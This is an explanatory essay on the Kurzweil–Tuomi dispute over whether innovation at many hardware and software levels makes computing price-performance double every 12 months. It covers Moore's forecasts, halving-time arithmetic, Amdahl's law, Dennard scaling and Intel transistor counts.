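# Does innovation at many levels of hardware and software give computing a 12-month doubling time?

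## The claim of a 12-month doubling time and the objection to it

Since the 1960s computers have become faster and cheaper at compounding rates, a trend usually called Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the broader claim that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about once a year, because engineers improve computers at many levels at the same time and the improvements multiply. Ilkka Tuomi, a researcher on innovation, argues that the evidence shows no such regular trend, and that the rate anyone finds depends on what they choose to measure.

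### Chips, line width and doubling time

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries a whole electronic circuit. Its most important parts are transistors, tiny switches that compute and store data. In the early 1960s, most circuits still consisted of separate transistors, resistors and capacitors that workers wired together by hand, according to Chris Mack, a specialist in chip printing, in *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015). Fairchild Semiconductor's first silicon chip, announced in 1961, had four transistors.

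Manufacturers print these structures onto the silicon with light. Line width, or feature size, is the size of the smallest structures they can print. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, gave line widths of about 25 micrometres for the first chips of 1961 and 5 micrometres for a chip of 1975. Because parts shrink in both length and breadth, this fivefold reduction makes room for up to 25 times as many components in the same area, which is one doubling every 36 months over the 14 years. The number of components on a whole chip can grow faster than this, because manufacturers also made chips larger and left less empty space between the parts.

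Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at a steady rate of growth. A quantity with a doubling time of T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. The equivalent for a falling price is the halving time, and it is easy to get the conversion wrong. A quantity that grows 41 percent a year doubles in about 24 months, but a price that falls 41 percent a year halves in about 16 months.

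Price-performance is the computing work that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The main difficulty is that "work" might mean instructions per second or the time a machine takes to finish a real task, and these may improve at different rates.

### Moore's one year and two years, and the 18 months he never claimed

Moore's first statement of the trend was about cost. As head of research at Fairchild, he considered in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965) how many components it was most economical to put on a chip. A simple chip cost nearly the same to make however many components it held, so adding components lowered the cost of each. Past a certain point, crowding reduced the yield (the share of chips that work) and the cost per component rose again. For each generation of manufacturing, some number of components therefore gave the lowest cost per component. Tuomi's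 *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (November 2002) uses Moore's cost curves to put this number at about 10 in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975. With the number doubling every year, a chip would go from about 64 components to 65,000.

In 1975 Moore revised this forecast to a slower rate. Part of the growth had come from cleverly packing components closer together, and he thought there was little room left for that. Further growth would have to come from finer dimensions and larger chips, so by the end of the decade "the new slope might approximate a doubling every two years". Tuomi points out that Moore also changed what he was counting, from the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component in 1965 to those on the most complex chip that anyone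 could make in 1975. In a chart Moore published in 1979, most of Intel's recent chips were between ten and a thousand times below the most complex chip possible at the time.

Mack considers Moore's 1965 forecast very nearly right, since by 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components. Tuomi is more critical, pointing out that the chip stored 16,384 bits, that Moore counted it as having 64,000 components in his calculations, and that Intel soon dropped it. If Mack's count is right, the chip had about half the components Moore had forecast, but missing one doubling in ten lengthens the doubling time only from 12 months to about 13.

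Neither forecast contains the figure of 18 months, although Intel's website attributed it to Moore's 1965 paper as late as April 2002. "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years," Moore told an interviewer in 2000. He explained that a colleague at Intel had arrived at 18 months by combining the two-year rule with the rise in clock speed. Histories of the law, including Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*, name David House, an Intel executive, in connection with the figure. So the figure described the performance of processors, which improves with more transistors and with running them faster. Moore used it in that sense himself in a 1997 speech, when he expected processor performance to double every 18 to 24 months.

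Tuomi doubts this account of the origin of the 18-month figure, because the figure was already common in the 1980s, when clock speeds rose only slowly. But the data he cites support the account better than he allows. They show the clock speed of desktop computers rising about fourfold in the first decade, which is two doublings. Component counts that double every two years add five more, which makes seven doublings in 120 months, or one about every 17 months.

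### The exchange between Tuomi and Kurzweil

In 2002, Tuomi objected to the popular versions of Moore's law. He argued that people had stretched a count of components in three steps. Bill Gates spoke of a chip's processing power doubling every 18 months, which depends on time and on what the components do. Al Gore spoke of computing power, which also includes memory, other hardware and software. The economist Robert Gordon said the price of computing power halved every 18 months, which made the law a claim about markets as well. Tuomi conceded that any of these claims might be true even if Moore never made it, and he examined the evidence for each.

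Tuomi reported that none of them held up. Transistor counts on Intel's processors took 22 to 54 months to double, depending on the period. Intel's ratings in millions of instructions per second doubled in a little over three years, and after 1982 they did not rise for about three and a half years. He thought the claim had no definite meaning for whole computers, because speed depends on the task and the people who maintain the standard test suites had deliberately made new versions incompatible with old ones. He also objected that people drawing the charts can make an irregular trend look like a straight line by choosing which date to use for a chip. A 16-kilobit memory chip was on sale in 1976, but going by the volume shipped it belongs in about 1983.

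Tuomi's evidence on prices needs a correction. Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that quality-adjusted desktop prices, which allow for changes in what a computer can do, fell about 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent from 1989 to 1994, and 41 percent from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converts these rates into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months, but those are the doubling times of quantities that *grow* by 18, 34 and 41 percent a year. Prices that fall at these rates halve in about 42, 20 and 16 months. The corrected figures show that the 18-month rule was roughly true of desktop prices in the late 1990s, so Tuomi's verdict that the evidence does not support it is too strong for those years. His doubts about regularity still hold, because the pace changed so much from one period to the next. His point about method also holds, since another economist, Ariel Pakes, estimated that prices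 fell only about 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, a halving time of 45 months. None of these halving times is as short as 12 months.

Tuomi then challenged Kurzweil directly in a second paper, *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change*. In August, KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced that the two would debate at the Accelerating Change '03 conference, and in September Kurzweil replied in writing. He agreed that people had misattributed the 18-month figure and that line width alone gives a doubling time of about 36 months. But he argued that "the multiple levels in which innovation takes place" bring the total close to 12 months, and his own worked example came to about 13.

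His list of levels starts with transistors, which become smaller, cheaper and faster. Processor designers then add pipelining (starting one instruction before the previous one has finished), caches (small, fast memories close to the parts that compute) and parallel execution (several units working during the same clock tick). They also improve the instruction set (the basic operations a processor can carry out) and lengthen the word (the number of bits the processor handles at a time). Software is a further level.

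Kurzweil also gave a shorter version of the argument in *The Singularity*, a talk on the website Edge. He reasoned that every two years engineers put twice as many transistors on a chip and each transistor runs twice as fast, so computing power quadruples in two years, which means it doubles every 12 months. He gives the principle behind this in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, where he calls innovation "multiplicative, not additive".

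The short version claims too much. It needs clock speed to double every two years, or rise 32-fold in a decade. In the data Tuomi used, clock speed rose fourfold in the first decade and somewhat less than tenfold between 1986 and 1995, and it rose much faster only from about 1994. The multiplication also yields transistor cycles (one transistor available for one tick of the clock), which measure what a chip could do. How much work the chip finishes depends on how well its design and programs use the transistors, which is why the longer list matters to Kurzweil's case.

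Tuomi's 2002 paper includes much of the same list. He describes processors that start operations before earlier ones have finished, or that run several execution units at once, and he calls better compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions) a main driver of improvements in processing power. He and Kurzweil hardly differ over the mechanisms, or over the fact that different measures double at different speeds, but they draw opposite conclusions. Kurzweil argues that any single measure understates the total improvement because there are so many sources of it. Tuomi concludes that nobody can determine a chip's processing power from the chip itself any more, and that claims about "computing power" doubling are not based on a fixed measure.

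This matters most for software, which can either speed up computing or slow it down. Better compilers get more out of the same hardware. But Tuomi also cites Wirth's law, the complaint that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up, and a remark by Moore that many tasks took longer on his newer, faster machine with Windows 95 than on the older one with Windows 3.1. Such slowdowns don't affect price-performance measured in operations per dollar, but they cancel some or all of the gain if it is measured by how long a person waits for a document to open.

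Tuomi and Kurzweil also disagree about whether the trend is regular. Tuomi tests for a steady exponential, which he thinks would be surprising because it would mean that demand had no effect on chip makers' progress. He points to the slump of 1984 and 1985, when customers wanted about a third of what they had predicted and prices collapsed. Kurzweil does not claim a constant rate. He says price-performance took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century and two years around 1950, and now takes about one. Nor does his argument require any one technology to improve smoothly. In his account, each technology starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, and then the next one takes over, as when relays gave way to vacuum tubes, tubes to transistors, and separate transistors to chips. A changing doubling time therefore does not refute Kurzweil, though a lengthening one would be awkward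 for him. In Tuomi's own evidence, Intel's transistor counts took longer and longer to double between the early 1970s and the late 1990s, but the fall in desktop prices sped up.

Later writers have not settled the dispute. Denning (2017) presents models of exponential doubling at each of several levels and observes that the speed of supercomputers depends on at least eight technologies besides the chips, which is close to Kurzweil's view. Kressel, in a chapter for the OECD, warns that a single metric can mislead and argues that there is no reliable general metric because computing systems differ so much in scale and function. Both can be right, since many levels may improve exponentially even if no one number combines them for every purpose.

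### What a few months are worth

The gap between 12 months and 36 sounds small, but compounding makes it enormous.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024-fold | about 1.1 trillion-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100-fold | about 107 million-fold |
| 24 months | 41% | 32-fold | about 1 million-fold |
| 36 months | 26% | about 10-fold | about 10,000-fold |

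Over forty years, doubling every 12 months leads to a level about 100 million times higher than doubling every 36 months. In Tuomi's transistor example, a buyer at the slower rate would need 100 million chips to get as many transistors as one chip provides at the faster rate.

The economist Arnold Kling, commenting on Tuomi's paper, thought the data suggested a doubling time closer to three years, and he singled out Kurzweil's long-range predictions as the place where this would matter. In his Edge talk, Kurzweil expected that within about twenty years a thousand dollars would buy computing hardware equal to the human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second. Doubling every 12 months gives about a millionfold gain in twenty years, while doubling every 36 months gives about a hundredfold gain. At the slower rate, a millionfold gain takes sixty years.

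## How rates of improvement at several levels combine

Kurzweil's claim that improvements multiply has an exact form. Suppose the number of transistors a dollar buys doubles every T1 months, and the speed at which each transistor runs doubles every T2 months. After t months the dollar buys 2^(t/T1) times as many transistors, each running 2^(t/T2) times as fast, so the product has grown by 2^(t/T1 + t/T2). The exponents add, and the product therefore has a doubling time T that satisfies

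1/T = 1/T1 + 1/T2

Every further factor adds another term on the right.

Rates of improvement are easier to combine by counting doublings. A quantity that doubles every 36 months completes a third of a doubling each year, so the product of three such quantities doubles every 12 months. The product of two quantities that each double every 24 months also doubles every 12 months, as in Kurzweil's Edge talk.

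When the combined doubling time is already close to 12 months, adding even a very slow level of improvement can shift it. Adding one that doubles only once in ten years shortens a 13-month doubling time to 11.7 months. If a level gets worse, its rate is subtracted. For example, if heavier software halved the speed of everyday tasks every 36 months, users would see a 12-month doubling in hardware speed as an 18-month doubling.

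### From a yearly price fall to a halving time

Economists usually report the cost of computing as a yearly percentage fall, which has to become a halving time before it can enter the sum. A price that falls by a fraction d each year keeps 1 − d of its value, so the halving time in years is

ln 2 / −ln(1 − d)

If a price falls 32 percent a year, one dollar becomes 68 cents after one year and 46 cents after two, so the price halves in about 22 months. Tuomi gave 30 months, making the same mistake as with desktop prices, and Kurzweil correctly pointed out the error.

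The slip runs all through the 2002 paper. Tuomi also converted the 20 to 30 percent yearly falls that economists had found by about 1990 into halving times of 45 and 32 months. The right figures are 37 and 23. The faster the price falls, the larger the error becomes in proportion:

| Yearly change | Halving time if the price falls at this rate | Doubling time if a quantity grows at this rate |
|---|---|---|
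| 15% | 51 months | 60 months |
| 20% | 37 months | 46 months |
| 30% | 23 months | 32 months |
| 32% | 22 months | 30 months |
| 45% | 14 months | 22 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 21 months |

On Tuomi's method, a price that halved every year would appear to take 21 months to halve. The 18-month rule requires prices to fall 37 percent a year, but under his conversion they would have to fall at least 59 percent.

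This changes one of his conclusions. He rejected chip prices as a possible basis for the 18-month rule because they followed no simple trend. But in the index he cites, which Grimm built in 1998, memory chip prices fell about 41 percent a year from 1974 to 1979 and 37 percent a year from 1980 to 1985. Those are halving times of 16 and 18 months, so the rule described memory prices well for about twelve years. From then until 1996, prices fell about 19 percent a year, halving every 39 months.

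The economist William Nordhaus reports in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that early studies found computer prices falling 15 to 30 percent a year, while recent studies found 25 to 45 percent. At those rates, prices halve every 51 to 23 months in the early studies and every 29 to 14 months in the recent ones. Even the fastest estimate is slightly slower than a 12-month halving.

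### Kurzweil's count of transistor cycles

In Kurzweil's worked example, the average price of a transistor fell by a factor of about five million from 1968 to 2002, which is 22 halvings, or one roughly every 18 months. Clock speed rose about a thousandfold, which is 10 doublings, or one roughly every 41 months. Together, these gains halved the cost of a transistor cycle 32 times in 34 years, or about every 13 months. Both came largely from making transistors smaller.

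In a later talk, Kurzweil (2007) said that the cost of a transistor cycle halves every 1.1 years, and that pipelining, caching and other innovations shorten the halving time to one year. By the combination rule, design contributes the difference between one doubling a year and one doubling every 1.1 years, which is 0.09 doublings a year, or one doubling in about 11 years. On these figures, cheaper and faster transistors supply ten of every eleven doublings, and processor design supplies the other.

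Most of Kurzweil's list deals with processor design, but that part hardly affects his total, which is odd for an argument about innovation at many levels. Manufacturing also has many levels, which is how a 36-month doubling from line width alone becomes an 18-month halving in the price of a transistor.

The remainder is also too small for his data to measure. One doubling a year would make 34 doublings between 1968 and 2002. A halving time of 1.1 years makes 31. With the same rise in clock speed added to each, the five million-fold price fall makes 32, and the figures in the 2007 talk (one transistor for a dollar in 1968, ten million in 2002) make 33. That leaves three, two or one doublings for design, a contribution of eightfold, fourfold or twofold, depending on which of his figures one uses.

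Other evidence suggests a much larger gain from design. According to Tuomi, the Intel 8088, the chip in the original IBM PC, took about 12 clock ticks per instruction on average, while processors in 2002 could complete three or more instructions per tick. That is at least a 36-fold improvement, or five doublings. But designers achieved it partly by using far more transistors for each instruction, and Kurzweil's sum already includes those transistors.

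### Moore's breakdown of 1975

Moore had done a calculation of this kind nearly thirty years earlier, for the number of components on the most complex chips. He started with the first planar transistor of 1959, which counts as one component, and ended with a 1975 memory chip that used charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which store data as small packets of electric charge. He split the growth over that period into three factors.

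| Factor | Growth, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chip area | 20-fold | 4.3 | 44 months |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32-fold | 5.0 | 38 months |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100-fold | 6.6 | 29 months |
| All three together | about 64,000-fold | 16 | 12 months |

The cleverness lay mainly in better ways of isolating components from one another and in a type of transistor that packs more tightly.

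Tuomi objected that Moore never measured the contribution of cleverness. Moore measured chip area and line widths, which together explain a 640-fold increase. He then calculated the factor of 100 for cleverness as the remainder needed to reach the 65,000-fold increase that one doubling a year called for, so the three factors were bound to multiply to that rate. Tuomi also objected that the CCD memory did not have 64,000 components.

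Both objections are correct, but they have little effect on the total. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, counted 32,000 components on the chip, two for each bit. This makes the cleverness factor about 50 and the total 15 doublings in 16 years, or one every 12.8 months. Counting one component per bit makes the factor about 26 and the total 14 doublings, or one every 13.7 months. The estimate of the cleverness factor varies fourfold, but the overall doubling time changes by less than two months.

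Tuomi overstates how much of the growth came from cleverness. Schaller's 1996 history put this share, the part other factors leave unexplained, at about a third, and Tuomi changed it to two thirds. Because the factors multiply, it makes sense to measure each one's share in doublings. Cleverness accounts for 6.6 of Moore's 16 doublings, or 42 percent. If the chip had 32,000 components, it accounts for 5.7 of 15, or 38 percent. Both figures are closer to Schaller's estimate than to Tuomi's.

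Moore's slower forecast depended on the share of past growth he credited to chip area and finer lines. He expected at most another fourfold gain from cleverness, since a CCD memory has no empty space left to squeeze out. Chip area and finer lines alone had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore forecast 24 months because he had rounded their contribution down to half of the total. In 1995 he said the true share was "more like 60 percent", but that he had not thought the data good enough to press the point.

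He also expected the slowdown to begin in about five years, because he knew that Intel had CCD memories of 64 and 256 kilobits on the way. Intel never sold them, because stray alpha particles from the packaging material could wipe out stored bits and CCDs were especially sensitive to them, so the slowdown began at once.

This makes the episode a fair test of the combination rule. In 1995 Moore redrew his line, starting from 32,000 components in 1975 and using only the rates for area and finer lines, and found that the chips of the next twenty years had stayed very close to it. A rough check supports him if capacitors are counted too. He expected the 64-megabit memory chip, which has about 67 million transistors, in 1995 or 1996. That is 11 doublings from 32,000 in 20 or 21 years, or one every 22 to 23 months, between the 21 months of the redrawn line and the 24 months of the forecast. But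 the 1975 figure includes every component, while the later one includes only transistors. Each bit in such a memory also needs a capacitor, and including those makes 12 doublings, or one every 20 to 21 months, which fits the redrawn line.

### When multiplying is legitimate

Moore's multiplication is valid because the number of components on a chip always equals its area times the number of components per unit of area. Kurzweil makes a stronger assumption. In the appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he lists a new type of circuit, better wiring on the chip, pipelining and the fast Fourier transform (a quick method for splitting a signal into its frequencies), and states that each raises computing power by an independent multiple. Whether that holds depends on several conditions.

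Kurzweil multiplies the average price of a transistor by the clock speed of processors, but the two figures cover different sets of chips. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, calculated the average price by dividing the industry's revenue by the number of transistors it shipped, including those in memory chips, which do not run at the processor's clock speed. He noted that memory transistors cost less than the average and processor transistors somewhat more. The product of price and clock speed therefore does not describe any actual chip. It can still have the right doubling time, but only if the prices of memory and processor transistors fell at the same rate.

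The prices also need to be adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices in the United States rose roughly fivefold between 1968 and 2002. If Kurzweil's transistor prices are unadjusted, as they seem to be, correcting them adds more than two halvings to his total. This helps his case, and the correction is about as large as the contribution his sum leaves for processor design.

A gain in one quantity may not be a gain in another. Larger chips raised Moore's component count, but they cost more to make. Moore observed that finished silicon had sold for about a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. If so, making chips larger does not lower the cost per component, and the 20-fold increase in area has to be left out of the calculation. The remaining factors, 32 and 100, multiply to 3,200, or one doubling every 16 to 17 months. Using the 32,000-component chip gives one every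 18 months. Moore's remark in 1975 that the cost per function had fallen "several thousand-fold" fits 3,200 much better than 65,000. So components per dollar did not double annually, even in the years when components per chip did.

Double counting is the hardest error to avoid. Intel's 300 MHz Celeron processor of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and Tuomi notes that a second version released a couple of months later had 19 million. The additional transistors were cache memory, which only reduces the time the processor spends waiting for data. Transistor cycles rose about two and a half times, but most programs would have sped up far less. Multiplying the growth in transistors by the speed-up from the cache counts the same improvement twice. If the growth in transistors is already counted, the cache should enter as the speed-up divided by that growth, a factor that can easily be below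 one.

The factors are also not independent when improving one makes another worse. Designers can raise clock speed by cutting each instruction into shorter steps, so that less happens in each tick. Intel's competitor AMD complained in 2001 that the rapid rise in Intel's clock speeds mainly reflected this trade-off, and that Intel needed a faster clock to keep up with processors that did more per tick. AMD had an interest in making this argument, but the trade-off is real. The net gain is the rise in clock speed minus the loss in work per tick.

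Kurzweil also relies on independence between levels to explain why the trend is smooth. In the 2007 talk he compared the industry to a gas, which is predictable as a whole even though each particle moves at random. The comparison works if setbacks at different levels are unrelated, because then they tend to cancel out. But a slump in demand, such as that of 1984 and 1985, cuts investment at many levels at once, and those effects add up.

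Finally, gains can be multiplied together only if they apply to the same work. The fast Fourier transform greatly speeds up a program that analyses sound but does not help one that sorts names, so multiplying its gain by the gains from pipelining gives a correct total only for the sound program.

### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

Even factors that pass all these tests do not multiply when they act on different parts of a task. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the point in 1967. If a share p of the running time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

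1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a processor spends 80 seconds of a 100-second task computing and 20 seconds waiting for data. A processor twice as fast cuts the total to 40 + 20 = 60 seconds, a speedup of 1.67 times. A processor ten times as fast cuts it to 28 seconds, a speedup of 3.6 times. Even an infinitely fast processor would still wait 20 seconds, so the speedup can't exceed five times.

The waiting usually gets shorter as well, only more slowly. Let the computing time halve every 12 months and the waiting time every 36:

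| Year | Computing | Waiting | Whole task | Doubling time of speed over the last three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 s | 20 s | 100 s | |
| 3 | 10 s | 10 s | 20 s | 15.5 months |
| 6 | 1.25 s | 5 s | 6.25 s | 21 months |
| 9 | 0.16 s | 2.5 s | 2.66 s | 29 months |
| 12 | 0.02 s | 1.25 s | 1.27 s | 34 months |

Rates of improvement add when the factors multiply, but not when the improvements apply to different parts of a task. The whole task then improves at first at nearly the rate of the faster-improving part, here the processor, and slows towards the rate of the other part, until further gains in the processor hardly matter. Tuomi pointed to this sort of bottleneck when he argued that the processor rarely determines a computer's power, because its links to memory and other devices are about ten times slower than the connections inside the chip.

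The example holds the task fixed, but people with faster machines often take on larger tasks, in which computing may again fill most of the time. Engineers also work on whatever is slowest. Caches exist because memory lagged behind processors, and a cache that removes most of the waiting lets users benefit from the gain in clock speed. Some of the innovations on Kurzweil's list may therefore add little to the total as separate factors but still be necessary for the others to have their full effect. This may be why his figures leave only one doubling in 11 years for design, since much of the designers' work went into preserving the gains from other innovations.

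### How the end points change the answer

Even with a perfectly chosen set of factors, the rate depends on the dates. Kurzweil's appendix calculates growth from two points, by taking the difference between the logarithms of the later and earlier values and dividing by the number of years. In terms of doubling time, this is

T = years × log 2 / (log of later value − log of earlier value)

A doubling time calculated from two dates depends only on the values at those dates. If one of the values is wrong by a factor of two, the calculation gains or loses one doubling. Losing one lengthens a 12-month doubling time to 13.3 months over 10 years, but only to 12.4 months over 34 years. A long span therefore reduces the effect of bad data, but it also hides any change in the rate of improvement.

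The choice of dates for each chip can also distort the doubling time. Tuomi gives the example of the 16-kilobit memory chip, which went on sale in 1976 but would be dated to about 1983 by volume. The one-gigabit chip holds 65,536 times as much, or 16 doublings. Manufacturers demonstrated it in 1997, introduced it in 1999 and expected volume production in 2003. Measuring from the first sale of the small chip to volume production of the large one gives a doubling time of 20 months. Measuring from the volume date of the small chip to the demonstration of the large one gives 10.5 months. The fair comparison, between the dates on which each chip first came out, gives about 17 months.

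The rate of improvement in a single year can be far from the long-run average. In Grimm's index, quality-adjusted processor prices fell by an average of 35 percent a year from 1985 to 1996, or one halving in 19 months. They fell 12 percent in 1988 and 66 percent in 1995, which are halving times of 65 months and 8 months.

If improvement is accelerating, as Kurzweil believes, the average rate over a period is lower than the rate at its end. In an appendix published in 2005, he fits a curve to the calculations per second that $1,000 bought during the twentieth century. On that curve, the doubling time averages 25 months over the whole century and 19 months from 1950 to 2000, and is between 14 and 15 months in 2000. He also writes there that computing power doubles every year "now", but the curve reaches that rate only in about 2015.

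The transistor-cycle calculation also depends on the choice of 1968 and 2002 as endpoints, because clock speeds levelled off within a few years of 2002. Without faster clocks, the remaining gain comes from the price of a transistor, which halved about every 18 months. To keep the total at 12 months, the combined contribution of processor design and everything else would have to double about every 35 months, roughly four times as fast as the one doubling in 11 years implied by Kurzweil's figures.

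## Chip manufacturing: line width, transistor density, transistor cost and clock speed

In Kurzweil's calculation, nearly all the doublings come from cheaper and faster transistors, and he attributes both to better manufacturing. Chip makers print many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut it apart. They call each new generation of the manufacturing process a node.

### How finer lines make denser chips

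In Kurzweil's data, the line width of memory chips halves every 5.4 years. Halving the line width quadruples transistor density, so density doubles every 2.7 years, or 32 months.

Manufacturers reduce line width in steps called nodes. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) describes each node as a 30 percent cut in line width, which roughly halves a transistor's area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and so doubles density. The time between nodes is therefore the doubling time of density. It was about three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, and about two years from then until 2014. Flamm credits the faster pace to an industry roadmap that American chip makers began in the early 1990s so that suppliers of lenses, materials and software would know when to have the next generation ready.

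Nodes are still named after a length, such as "5 nm" (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), but the names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. At the 5 nm node, the distance from one transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it) to the next is 48 nm, and the distance between neighbouring wires is 36 nm, according to the industry roadmap cited in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Brooks counts a thousandfold reduction in line width from the 10 micrometres of Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, to the 10 nm node of 2017, though the last part of that reduction is partly a matter of naming.

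Counting transistors avoids the problem. Brooks gives the 4004 as 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres, or about 190 per square millimetre. PhoneArena's *Move to 2nm process node will have TSMC raking in the dough* puts the 2020 5 nm process of TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips designed by other firms), at 130 to 170 million per square millimetre. That is between 19 and 20 doublings in the 49 years from 1971, or one every 30 months. Calculating from the node names would give 22 doublings. Even one doubling every 30 months may be slightly too fast, because foundries usually quote the density of their most compact circuits, and finished chips are less dense.

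### Why transistor counts and prices improved faster than density

The number of transistors on Intel's leading processors doubled about every 24 months, and in Kurzweil's data the average price of a transistor halved about every 19 months. Both changes were much faster than the growth in transistor density, which doubled every 32 months when calculated from his line widths.

Most of the difference for transistor count comes from larger chips. The Chip Letter gives an area of 20 square millimetres for Intel's 8080 in the mid-1970s and 425 for Apple's recent M1 Max, a doubling roughly every ten years. By the combination rule, a quantity that doubles every 32 months needs a second factor that doubles about every eight years to reach 24 months, so better layouts needed to add only a little. Memory chips gained more from sources other than finer lines. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* lists chips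 of 1, 4 and 16 kilobits for 1972, 1975 and 1978, a fourfold rise every three years. Finer lines doubled capacity at each step, and larger chips and smaller memory cells had to supply the other doubling. Flamm reports that this 18-month doubling became a revised Moore's law. That would explain why the 18-month figure was already common in the 1980s, which Tuomi thought hard to reconcile with the story about clock speeds.

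Larger chips do not help with cost, for which Flamm uses an identity:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a unit of good silicon × silicon area per transistor

If the first term stays constant, the cost halves with every node, falling 21 percent a year when nodes come every three years and almost 30 percent when they come every two. Kurzweil's halving time of 19 months is a fall of about 35 percent a year, so finer lines cannot explain all of it.

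Manufacturers had to work to keep the processing cost nearly constant. Each node needed more expensive equipment, and the cost of processing a square centimetre rose 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998. Manufacturers offset this by raising yields and periodically moving to larger wafers. Enormous sales also spread the price of a factory, which doubled every three years according to *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, over more and more transistors.

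The rest of the fall in price came from fitting more into the same area without finer lines. Engineers redesigned memory cells, stacked layers of wiring above the transistors and later built parts of the transistors upwards. Flamm cites a 62 percent cut in the footprint of a memory cell between 1995 and 2004. He treats this as additional to the gain from finer lines, so the cut is presumably relative to line width, in which case it added 1.4 doublings of memory density in nine years. A growing share of memory transistors, which cost less than average, may also have pulled the average price down.

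### Dennard scaling: a second gain from the same shrink

Smaller transistors also switched faster. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out how to shrink a transistor without overheating the chip, by reducing the supply voltage in the same proportion as the dimensions. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage, and both fall as the transistor shrinks.

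The table covers one node, in which dimensions shrink to 0.7 of their former size. The last two columns are for the case where the voltage can't fall any further.

| Change per node | Voltage falls too | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times faster | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.34 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
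| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Heat per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

While the voltage fell, each node doubled the number of transistors in a given area and let them run 1.4 times as fast for the same heat, which gives one and a half doublings of transistor cycles. With constant wafer costs, the price of a transistor cycle would halve every 24 months if new nodes came every three years and every 16 months if they came every two. In Kurzweil's figures, clock speeds doubled every 41 months, faster than the 48 months Dennard's rule gives even with a new node every two years. Designers made up the difference by having chips do less work in each clock cycle.

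The scheme failed in the mid-2000s, in about 2006 according to The Chip Letter. The supply voltage must stay well above the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on, so lowering the supply voltage meant lowering the threshold too. As the threshold falls, the current that leaks through switched-off transistors grows exponentially. Chip makers therefore stopped lowering the supply voltage at around one volt, and heat became the limit on chip speed. At a fixed voltage, a denser chip runs hotter even if its clock speed stays the same, as the last column shows.

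Distance also limits clock speed. Brooks points out that light travels only 30 millimetres, about the width of a very large chip, in one tick of a 10 GHz clock. Signals in the wiring are slower. Manufacturers turned to chips with several processors, which perform more operations per second but do not speed up a simple program in proportion.

Intel sold a 3.8 GHz desktop processor in 2004. The 2023 edition of the industry roadmap, as quoted in The Chip Letter, puts the practical maximum at 5 to 6 GHz because of power. Even at 6 GHz, the increase over those 19 years would be only two thirds of a doubling, a rate of one doubling in about 29 years.

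Without the gain from faster clocks, Kurzweil's 13-month doubling time becomes 18 or 19 months. He could not have seen this in his own chart, because nearly all of its clock speeds for 2001 to 2016 were forecasts by an industry that still expected clock speeds to keep rising. He took them from a roadmap published in 2002, according to the source note *Microprocessor Cost per Transistor*.

### The dispute over Intel's transistor counts

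Tuomi plotted every Intel processor up to the Pentium III and Celeron and found that the number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months in the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Kurzweil plotted only the leading chip of each date and found a smooth doubling every 24 months. His trend line accounts for 98.7 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the counts.

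Tuomi's own end points agree with Kurzweil. Growth from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million on the Pentium 4 in 2000 is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24.5 months. Tuomi remarks that the Pentium 4 has about 10 million fewer transistors than a two-year doubling predicts, but that gap is less than a third of a doubling.

Transistor counts grew much less regularly between the end points than the R-squared suggests. The Pentium II of 1997 had 7.5 million transistors, while doubling every two years from 1971 would have given 18 million, so it was more than two and a half years behind schedule. Such gaps hardly affect the R-squared because the series covers 14 doublings. If the points are evenly spread, an R-squared of 0.987 still allows a typical deviation from the trend of almost half a doubling, or about 11 months of progress.

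Two features of the data make Tuomi's 54 months a poor measure of manufacturing. First, Intel sold each design in many versions (18 of the Pentium II alone), and every later version with the same number of transistors flattens the trend line. Second, the count depends on where Intel put the cache. The Pentium Pro and Pentium II had their larger cache on separate chips in the same package, so its transistors weren't counted. The count jumped when Intel moved this memory onto the processor, as it did with the second Celeron, and most of the Pentium 4's 42 million transistors were cache.

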